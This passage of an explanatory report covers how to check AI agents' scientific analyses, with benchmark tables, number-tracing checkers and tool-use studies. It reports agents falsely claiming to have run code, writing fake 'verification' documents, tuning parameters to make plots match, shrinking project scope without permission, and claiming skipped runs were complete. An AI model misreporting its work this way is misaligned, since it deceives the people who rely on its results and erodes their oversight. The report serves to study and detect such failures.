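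The value of a flag depends on how common faults are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scientific scripts are faulty. At the rates for a single reading, the reviewer flags about 62 faulty scripts and 178 correct ones, so only about one flag in four points to a faulty script. Among the 760 scripts that pass, 38 are faulty, or 5%, down from 10%. That is a useful reduction for a few cents, but passing is far from a guarantee that a script is correct. By the same calculation, eight readings of the general functions lower the share of faulty programs only from 10% to 8.5%.

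The reviewer's instructions affected both how many faults it caught and how many correct steps it flagged. When the task description began with the whole scientific problem, the reviewer flagged 68.7% of the correct steps over eight readings, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Describing only the step reduced this to 36.0%, but the reviewer also caught fewer faulty steps. On the general functions, an added sentence told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. This raised the share of faults it caught by 31 percentage points and its false alarm rate by 21.

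Many of the missed bugs came from vague specifications. The first three families of reviewers missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions in every reading. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters judged that the written description didn't settle what the function should return. For example, if a request doesn't say how to handle blank readings, a reviewer has no basis for calling the code's handling of them a bug. These figures are approximate, because the raters made their judgments after the results were in and the scientific benchmark contains some faulty tests.

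Dong also planted faults in datasets. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112.

Newer models are better at recognising bad methods. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed models pairs of machine-learning experiments, one original and one with a planted flaw such as leakage, and asked which was the original. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a model got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, while Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored 78–79%. But comparing two versions is easier than ordinary review, because a reviewer normally has only one script and doesn't know whether it contains a flaw.

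### Reviewers that run the code

The largest test of agents reviewing each other's work lasted twelve weeks and involved 936 agents from 35 laboratories. They wrote 936 studies, shared their code and data, and ran their own journal. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the preprint on the test, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv.

At first, the journal's referees read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions acknowledged the limitation, but the referees couldn't distinguish an acknowledged weakness from a hidden one, so their objections were almost useless for telling whether a draft was still broken.

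When an outage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting papers and, within 15 minutes, found a serious mismatch between code and claims in each. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, much as the faulty trial script replaces a missing file with invented patients. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

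A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' ratings had some value, but only running the scripts showed which criticisms overturned a conclusion.

This is good evidence for giving an AI reviewer the code, the data and an interpreter, although it doesn't come from a controlled comparison of the same referees with and without those tools. Most of the studies involved small language models that were easy to rerun, so such checks would be harder for a week-long simulation or for confidential patient data. Many of the agents used models from the same families and missed the same kinds of errors.

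They also often misinterpreted results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. In the blood-pressure trial, the same mistake would be to conclude that the drug never causes dizziness because the difference in dizziness had a p-value of 0.08.

### What human reviewers catch and miss

People don't reliably catch these errors either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers miss most errors that researchers deliberately insert, agree with each other only weakly, and improve little with training. These findings concern research review in general, and few studies have carefully measured how many silent errors people find in agents' analysis code. The evidence already covered also suggests that people are unreliable reviewers, since most experts passed agents' reports that had reached opposite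 conclusions from the same data.

People found some errors that the agents missed, mostly when they knew the subject or had access to something the agents lacked. Nesta's analysts recognised the broken assumptions because they had worked on the original project. In the brain-imaging case, a person who inspected the code noticed that it counted effects in the wrong direction as support. Wu and colleagues had three things that few ordinary projects have together: a published script to compare against, a researcher with six years' experience to read the code, and the original study's analyst to confirm the findings.

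*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they differ from one another, as when a review combines models from different developers, reruns, formal checks and people. A second statistician who reads the same summary will probably miss what the first one missed, but a clinician who looks through the list of excluded patients may find something new.

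Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert check how the code selects patients and which variables go into the formula, because the agent made mistakes in both places without any visible sign. In the faulty script, the corresponding places are the three statements that load, join and fill the data. A reviewer with five minutes should check those statements alongside the row counts, because the lines that calculate the difference are correct.

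## Checking that reported numbers came from the analysis

A report can be wrong even when the program behind it is correct. The agent usually writes the report itself, so after the script prints −6.3, the agent can still copy the wrong number or describe work it never did.

### Claims of work that never happened

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 (*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*). The model had no code interpreter, but it told users that it had run Python code for them and often defended this claim when they questioned it. In one conversation, it claimed to have used its own laptop. Gemma 4 similarly claimed to have simulated the steel column.

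A reader with the record of tool calls can settle such a claim quickly, because if there is no call, no code ran.

An agent that runs code but claims to have done checks it skipped is harder to catch. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz, a Harvard professor, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a particle physics problem for two weeks in December 2025. The aim was to predict the shape of the debris from colliding electrons and positrons, near a point where the usual approximations fail. Schwartz gave only written instructions, and Claude did the algebra, simulations, plots and writing. After three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations.

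But a close reading of the draft showed that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the mistakes behind the mismatch. For one plot, Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one source was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known results, Claude wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

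Asking Claude whether it had checked something was little help, because it would write "verified" when it hadn't. The field's standard cross-checks worked better, and each one Schwartz took Claude through exposed bugs in the equations or the code. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, which caught many errors, though in a few places all three models missed the same terms. The most serious mistake took him hours to confirm. Claude had carried over the paper's central formula from a different physical system without adapting it.

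The corrected plot looked much like the faked one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye. This is one physicist's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it doesn't show how often agents fake plots. He still estimates that Claude made the work ten times faster.

### Nine agents and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark paper by Lee, Kim and colleagues (October 2026), gives a better idea of how often this happens. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own published or forthcoming papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects. For each project, the agent had the original paper, its code and data, substantial computing power and no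 time limit, and had to submit a paper with its code and logs.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether the paper describes the work truthfully. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission by reading it four times and answering a list of questions, such as whether the reported numbers can be traced to the logs. A paper failed if it failed any one of the questions. A paper can have more than one of the three most common problems, so it can count in several columns.

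| Agent (15 papers each) | Passed the integrity check | Paper and code don't match | Numbers contradict the records | False claims of completed work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
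| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| All 135 papers | 21 | 90 | 85 | 68 |

The instructions stated every condition in advance, including that each number in the paper had to trace to a log entry, so unclear rules don't explain the agents' errors. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest model in the test, did much better than the company's earlier models. Five of its papers contained contradicted numbers, compared with 14 of Claude Opus 5's. Claude Opus 5 had done no better than the older Claude Opus 4.8.

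The pass mark was strict. If a paper only had to pass 90% of the integrity questions, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21, all still from the top three agents. Many failures were also less serious than "integrity" suggests. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. Only two papers presented hard-coded values as computed results.

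### How an agent can check its work and miss four runs

Many of these agents did check their work before finishing. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a setting, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the runs included those families only at 7. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launcher, so the checker reported "41/41" runs complete even though the four planned runs at 6 had never started.

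The checker was comparing the launcher's list with itself, so it could detect a run that crashed but not one that the agent forgot to schedule. The agent kept trusting the checker in later reviews. The checker could have found the missing runs only if the list had come from the original plan.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 randomly chosen attempts and found overly lenient checks in 58. In one, Claude Opus 5 used four colour images, while the original experiment used 40. Its checks tested whether the calculation had converged on those four, and all passed. The agent mentioned the smaller number among the paper's limitations, but a reader could not have learned it from the list of passed checks.

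In 34 of the 64 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote the paper without fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the project without permission. More time didn't seem to help. Across different projects by the same agent, longer runs were no more likely to pass.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number might be an invention, or it might be a real result that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. To find out which is more common, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's submissions by hand against the agent's files.

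| Label | Numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Traceable: the files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Misattributed: the files give this value only for something else | 47 |
| Not found: nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a result: a setting, or an error in extracting the number | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed, meaning they were in the files but belonged to something else. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

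The mistakes followed a few patterns:

| In the paper | In the files |
| --- | --- |
| An average error of 0.045 | A standard deviation of 0.0453, from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the older method it was meant to beat |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run, or a different measure of error |
| An error of 0.144 for one version of the model | The error of another version |
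| A multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

In the blood-pressure trial, an agent would make the same kind of mistake if it reported −6.1 as the difference between the groups' changes, when it is the difference between their second readings.

The last row of the table points to a weakness in the four-in-five estimate. The agent's multiplier probably didn't come from a timer and only matched one by coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the final digits of reported numbers, so that they were certainly wrong, about 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, so a match is weak evidence that the agent misattributed a number rather than invented it.

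The patterns are better evidence, because a standard deviation in place of an average, or the old method's score in place of the new one's, looks like a mix-up between real results. The researchers report that only a few matches came from unrelated lines such as timers, but they don't count the cases in each pattern. Misattribution was probably the more common problem, but the 81% figure is less certain than it looks.

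Some of the six numbers that nobody found were quoted from earlier papers, and others seem to have come from calculations that the agent did while writing and never saved. So these six aren't proof that the agent made numbers up either.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two of the researchers independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Neither was an outsider, though, and when the first relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "misattributed".

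### Why searching for the number isn't enough

One automatic test is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In the two sets of labelled numbers, this test accepted 87% and 95% of the numbers that had no support. It cannot catch misattributed numbers, because they are by definition in the files.

Even an invented number tends to pass the search, because it matches a saved value by chance. Suppose the files contain 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A number reported to three decimal places has 1,000 possible values, so each saved value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rounding to it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the search finds a false match more than 99% of the time. With four decimal places, the chance of a false match falls to about 39%.

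Reporting more digits makes a number easier to trace, but it doesn't help when an agent copies the wrong result in full. To catch that error, a check has to compare how the paper describes the number with how the file describes it.

### A checker that reads the labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks whether reported numbers came from the analysis. It doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same verdicts every time.

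The checker first collects each number in the paper along with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters for a number in a sentence, or the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many things.

Next it collects every value, with its labels, from the files that the agent's programs wrote, such as logs and results files. It leaves out the agent's notes and the draft paper, because a number in the agent's prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It then checks each reported number in three steps.

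The checker looks for saved values that round to the reported number. It ignores large blocks of raw data because summary results are rarely found there.

**Scoring the words.** For each match, the checker counts the words that the paper's text and the file's label have in common:

score = shared words / (√(different words in the two together) × √(words in the paper's text))

The first square root lowers the score of a long, general label that shares a few words with almost anything. The checker keeps the highest score, which must be at least 0.12.

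**Trying decoys.** A wrong number could still get a good score if it happened to match a value with a similar label. So the checker makes ten decoys by moving the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last digit, and scores each decoy against the files in the same way. Then it calculates:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

If no decoy does as well as the real number, p is 1/11, or 0.09. If one does, p is 0.18. The checker certifies a number only when p is at most 0.1, so the real number has to beat every decoy.

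For example, the trial's script prints "The mean change in blood pressure differed by -6.3 mmHg (drug minus placebo)". That text has nine words, not counting small words. The value's label in results.json is `mean_difference_mmhg`, and the label and file name together have four words. The two sets of words share "mean" and "mmhg" and contain 11 different words in total, so the score is 2 / (√11 × √9) = 0.20.

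Suppose the same file also contains −6.1 under the label `second_reading_difference_mmhg`. One of the decoys for −6.3 is −6.1, which matches that value, but the label shares only "mmhg" with the sentence, so the match scores 0.09. No decoy scores above 0.20, and the checker therefore certifies −6.3.

If the agent had written −6.1 in the sentence instead, a search would have found it, but the checker would not certify it, because its score of 0.09 is too low. It also scores lower than one of its decoys, −6.3, which scores 0.20.

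Two numbers from the benchmark had the same outcome. One paper stated that the half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two saved values round to 0.8749, and the better match is 0.87487, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. That match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. The human labellers had also judged it traceable.

The other paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value appears 24 times in the agent's files, so a search alone would accept it. But the best match was a configuration setting the agent had chosen before the run, and it scored 0.11, which was 0.01 below the threshold. The checker left the number uncertified, and people had labelled it misattributed. The margin was narrow, but the researchers had fixed the threshold before anyone labelled a number.

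### How well the checker works

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and people had judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84–97%). On papers the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, it was right for 27 of 29.

Nearly all of that precision comes from the word scores. Adding the decoys didn't raise it and made the checker miss more traceable numbers. But the decoys help the checker reject invented numbers, reducing the share of deliberately wrong values it certifies from 19% to 1.3%.

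Because the checker is this cautious, it certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper from the benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best matches from the files, and asked it to label the number. The table compares the methods on 129 labelled results that were not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Accepted numbers that were traceable | Traceable numbers found |
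| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for the value | 127 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 98% | 54% |

Numbers that Claude accepted were as likely to be traceable as those the checker certified, and Claude found far more traceable numbers. But across all the labelled results, Claude also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all 19 of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. Claude would be better for clearing most of a long report quickly, and the checker would be better for catching misattributed numbers.

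The checker and Claude also work well together. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. When only Claude accepted it, it was traceable in 40 of 50, so a person should still check those numbers if they matter. But Claude had help from the checker, which had already picked the three most likely matches from thousands of saved values.

Neither method tests whether a result is correct, and neither does Claude Science's reviewer, so the −9.9 from the faulty trial script could pass if it had the right label. The checker also skips whole numbers, so it would not catch a paper that reports ten runs when the agent did nine, or 400 patients when the average used 378.

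### An unverified number isn't a false one

People judged most of the results that the checker didn't certify to be traceable, an estimated 57% in one set of papers and 72% in the other. A number is therefore not necessarily suspect just because the checker doesn't certify it.

In a paper with 100 reported results, the checker would certify about 23 and leave the other 77 uncertified. Of those 77, 44 to 55 would be traceable and 22 to 33 wouldn't, so a reader who rejected them all would be wrong about most of them.

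The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker found the right value, but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and most of its words described the other numbers. For six, the decoys scored as well as the real number, which happens in a large grid of similar results with similar labels. For the other 18, another saved value, often a log line or a value with a vague name such as "result", scored higher than the right one.

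Better labels would prevent many of these misses. An agent can make a number easier to check, with no extra work, by saving it as `mean_difference_mmhg` instead of `result_2`.

The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the leading agents' numbers are more traceable, arguing that the checker detects traceable numbers equally well for all the agents. It found 50% of them for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the rest.

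Those two figures can't show this. The researchers chose the labelled numbers so that about 40% of each paper's sample was certified, which makes the rates for different agents more similar. The checker also could hardly have certified 63% of all GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers if it found only half of the traceable ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from clearer labels in the files. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also rests on only 113 numbers from four papers.

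Claude Opus 5.5 is an exception. The judge rated its integrity nearly as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge's assessment includes about two or three questions per paper on whether numbers are traceable, so its rating mainly reflects the headline results. The researchers hypothesize that Claude Opus 5.5 reports those correctly but is less careful with the rest. Of the 14 uncertified numbers they checked by hand, some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers, and others came from calculations that the agent had never saved.

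### How much depends on the judge

The figure of 114 failures comes from one judge, GPT-6 Astra, which is also the agent that came first. To see how much this mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions.

| | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that passed the integrity check | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
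| Questions failed by OpenAI's agents | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Questions failed by Anthropic's agents | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Questions failed by open-weight agents | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude passed twice as many papers as GPT-6 Astra. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first. Since Claude is made by Anthropic, its ranking is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra wasn't simply favouring its own company.

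Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but there were so few papers that this could easily be chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, so the models may not fully explain the differences between the judges. Nobody has gone through the disagreements to see which judge was right more often.

The pass mark is all-or-nothing, so one changed answer can flip a verdict if it is the only failure. Lee and colleagues had each judge grade the same 52 submissions four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answers to individual integrity questions 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-6 Astra. But it reached the same overall integrity verdict in all four readings for only 69% of the submissions, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra.

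The benchmark's check against human experts doesn't answer this question either. The scientists agreed with the judge on every point about whether a paper had met its research goal, but they weren't asked to trace numbers to logs.

So the order of the groups is more reliable than the number of failures. We can safely conclude that many of these papers had serious mismatches with their records, but the exact share depends on the judge and on how many mismatches a reader will accept.

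### Tracing numbers by hand in one hour

A reader can do a useful check without any of this software, using the report, the folder of files the agent produced and the original request.

1. **Choose 15 numbers (5 minutes).** Take the five that the conclusion depends on most, and pick ten others at random. Include whole numbers such as patient counts, and don't let the agent choose.
2. **Look for missing work (10 minutes).** Using the original request, list the analyses that the agent was supposed to do, and find an output file for each. Ignore the agent's own checklist, which may have the same gap as the one that reported "41/41".
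3. **Trace the numbers (30 minutes).** Spend two minutes on each. Before opening any files, write down what the number is supposed to be: which measurement, which group, which statistic and which run. Search for the name of the quantity first, and only then compare the value.
4. **Reproduce the most important number (10 minutes).** Rerun the script that produced it. If that would take too long, recalculate the number from saved intermediate results.
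5. **Ask about the rest (5 minutes).** For any number still missing, ask the agent for the file and the line, then open the file. Don't accept "verified" as an answer.

Searching by name avoids most coincidental matches and finds numbers that a search by value would miss. If the file contains −6.2871, a search for "6.3" finds nothing, even though the number in the report was rounded correctly.

The results for four numbers from a report on the trial might look like this:

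| In the report | In the files | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The changes differed by −6.3 mmHg | `mean_difference_mmhg`: −6.2871 | Traceable |
| The margin of error is 1.2 mmHg | `standard_error_mmhg`: 1.23 | Misattributed: a 95% margin is about twice the standard error |
| The average covers 400 patients | `patients_analysed`: 378 | Contradicted: 400 is the number of rows in the raw file |
| The drug beat its target by 1.3 mmHg | Nothing | Not saved, but 6.3 − 5 = 1.3 |

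The error in the second row would be easy to miss, because 1.2 is in the right file and describes the right comparison. The error would also make the result look twice as precise as it is.

Numbers that a script inserted into the text need the same check. Filling them in automatically prevents copying mistakes, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that it would remove most of the misattribution they found, but the script can still take a value from the wrong place. In one attempt that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent skipped two required runs because they were expensive. Its script filled the gaps with results from other runs, which the agent had argued must be identical. The agent recorded this in a log of its attempts, but later stated that it had verified that all the experiments were complete.

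If one of the five main numbers is misattributed, the reader should send the report back, because the agent has probably made the same mistake elsewhere. If all 15 numbers are traceable, none of the main numbers is misattributed, but the ten random ones are only limited evidence about the rest. All ten would pass about 6% of the time if a quarter of the report's numbers had no support, and about 60% of the time if one in twenty had none.

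## Which route models choose by default

If an agent answers without running a tool or program, readers have no run to trace its numbers to. An agent that isn't told which route to take may call a tool for a sum it could have done itself, or answer in words when it needed a program. It may also work out the answer in words and then run code to confirm it.

### Too many calls on easy tasks

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, from May 2026, introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether models call tools when they need them. It has 18 environments, each a type of task with its own simulated tools, such as a calculator or a document search. Fifteen contain single questions, and three contain chains of three questions where each answer feeds into the next. The tasks cover three kinds of need for tools at three levels of difficulty.

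| Kind of need | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | The correlation between two lists of 20 numbers |
| Knowledge | The capital of France | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of an invented treaty |
| Following steps | The output of `print(2+3)` | All free half-hours among eight meetings | The first free hour among 15 meetings |
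| Solved without tools (average of six models) | 69.4% | 54.4% | 15.5% |

The six models tested were all open-weight, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Meta's Llama family. With no instruction about when to use tools, they averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 tool calls per question on the 2,250 single questions. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy questions, although it can solve about three quarters of them without tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the easy questions, but it can solve only 37% of them without tools, so many of its calls were useful.

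Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect, but telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls, including needed ones. Averaged over the six models, each call avoided on a hard task lowered accuracy nearly three times as much as each call avoided on an easy one.

The researchers also had the models reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Qwen3-14B then made 28% fewer calls and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it kept writing that it would call a tool and almost never made a valid call.

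### Predicting the need from a model's internal state

While a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers tested whether these numbers, taken just before the model replies, predict if it needs a tool. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task "tool needed" if the model failed. They then trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

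The probe's AUROC on the 2,250 test tasks was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the same measure as the AUC in the flight-delay study. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For example, if two tasks need a tool and three don't, there are six ways to pair one of each, and a probe that orders five of those pairs correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83.

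The title's "already know" overstates this evidence. Hard tasks look different from easy ones, with trillion-scale numbers and invented names, so the probe may partly detect how hard a question looks. It still scored at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, which suggests that it detects more than the level. At about 0.46 calls per task, Qwen3-4B reached 84.8% accuracy when steered with the original probe and 82.2% when steered with a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues. Without retraining, the original probe's AUROC on ordinary search questions was only about 0.67 to 0.80.

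The probe is useful regardless of what it detects. In the researchers' method, Probe&Prefill, software applies the probe to the model's hidden state and compares the resulting probability with a threshold. It then writes the first sentence of the model's reply, stating either that the model can answer directly or that it needs a tool. The model writes the rest and can still do the opposite. Raising the threshold leads to fewer tool calls.

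With the threshold at 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Results varied a lot between models.

| Model | "Use sparingly": calls | "Use sparingly": accuracy (points) | Probe&Prefill: calls | Probe&Prefill: accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | about −40% | −18.0 | −21% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −77% | −18.5 | −38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −54% | −16.3 | −45% | −1.3 |
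| Qwen3-32B | −20% | −0.8 | −52% | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23% | +2.0 | −36% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −22% | +1.1 | −34% | +5.2 |

The prompt hurt performance mostly in the three smaller Qwen models. In the other three models, it removed about a fifth of the calls with almost no loss in performance, and for Llama-3.1-8B it worked better than the probe. Probe&Prefill requires access to the model's hidden states, so people who use Claude or GPT through a company's service can't apply it themselves.

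The Llama models made too few tool calls on the chained questions. Llama-3.3-70B made 985 calls on 450 three-step tasks and got 62.4% right. With Probe&Prefill at its best threshold, it made 82% more calls and got 80.3% right.

### Skipping code that would have helped

Older models often failed to write code when they should have. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and earlier, all now long out of date, on 14 tasks that code can solve. When asked to multiply two numbers with a code interpreter available, GPT-4o answered small problems in words and wrote code for very large ones, and got both right. For medium-sized problems, it often answered in words and was wrong. It scored 84% overall, compared with 100% when the prompt told it to use code.

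In the Game of 24, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o never used the code interpreter and solved 18% of the problems, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini usually wrote code and solved 62%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's overconfidence, since it was better at reasoning in words and so relied on it more.

Models trained to write long reasoning can show the same habit. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered Python to three Qwen3 models on hard competition mathematics. Two were "Thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer, and the third was an "Instruct" model, which doesn't.

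| Model | Calls per problem | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.07 | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.00 | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.38 | 51.3% | 39.5% |

The larger Thinking model lost eight points even though it almost never called the tool. Running code can't explain that loss, which probably came from changing the prompt to offer the tool.

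Sometimes longer thinking makes a model skip a tool that it would otherwise have used. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, used Qwen3-8B to plan work and pass it to helper models, one of which ran Python. On one computational problem, the planner sent the work to the Python helper when thinking was switched off. With thinking switched on, it worked through the problem itself without running any code and reached a wrong answer. *CCTU* (2026) describes a similar failure in which ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro received feedback that it had to call certain tools, but its reasoning treated the calls as already made and it skipped them.

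These are single cases, and thinking usually helped in the same experiments. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, Żywot and colleagues found that thinking reduced the planner's tool calls to zero and raised its accuracy from 20% to 55%. Removing the Python helper didn't lower that score. In another case, the planner without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row, but with thinking it identified the problem and found the answer with one web search.

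In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, the model without written reasoning didn't use the spreadsheet tools and tried to call tools that didn't exist. Adding tools lowered its score but raised the score of the model that wrote out its reasoning first. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models use fewer tools than they need.

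### Running code to confirm an answer

An agent can also run code without relying on the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confirmatory tool use, and counts a case whenever a model writes an answer or final value before it calls Python. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did so in 81% of its runs on a set of mathematics problems, and those runs took 1.77 times as much computation as the others.

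That 81% comes from the combination of model and test with the clearest pattern, so it isn't a typical rate. The instructions may also have encouraged the pattern. In a sample prompt for another test, Su and colleagues instruct the model to verify all calculations with Python before it answers.

One of their examples concerns a lottery. A player picks four numbers from 1 to 10, the lottery draws four, and at least two matches win a prize. The task is to find the probability that all four match, given that she has won a prize. The related model Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out in words that 90 + 24 + 1 = 115 draws win a prize and only one matches completely, so the chance is 1 in 115. After checking this several times, it wrote a program that multiplied and added the same terms. The answer is right, but the program only repeated the formula, so if the model had left out the 24 draws with exactly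 three matches, its program would probably have left them out too. A program that listed all 210 possible draws and counted the winning ones would have tested the formula.

Cheng and colleagues give an example in which running code made a reasoning error harder to see. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had to count distinct arrangements and, reasoning in words, got 2,420 / 32 = 75.625, which can't be a count. The model then ran a single program that contained the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, which looks like a possible count. The model gave 75 as its answer, but the correct answer was 88.

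In the blood-pressure trial, a program like this might be:

```python
drug_change = -9.4
placebo_change = -3.1
print(round(drug_change - placebo_change, 1))
```

The program prints −6.3, but the model produced the two averages in its own text, and the program contains none of the 378 subtractions behind them. A reader who traces the number will still find it in the output of a real run, under a sensible description. If the model had misread the drug group's average as −9.9, the program would have printed −6.8, and that wrong result would have looked just as well supported.

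A program that loads trial.csv and calculates the difference from the readings is good evidence for −6.3, even if the model had already written that number, because anyone can rerun it and check each line. But it doesn't show how the model first got its answer, or what the model would have done if the output had been different. An agent with a number in mind may adjust the program until its output matches, like the one that tried several temperature ranges to match a published accuracy. It may also ignore the output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) labels a case "Tool Ignored" when the code returned the right result but the model's final answer was wrong.

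According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple probe can read a model's final answer from its internal state on some reasoning tasks before the model has written any reasoning. The answer may therefore be set before the model writes any code, even when the code appears first in the response.

Similar problems occur with images. *CodeV* (2025) examined models that write code to crop or enlarge parts of a picture. For one model, these operations supported the answer in fewer than 10% of cases.

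### What counts as an unnecessary call

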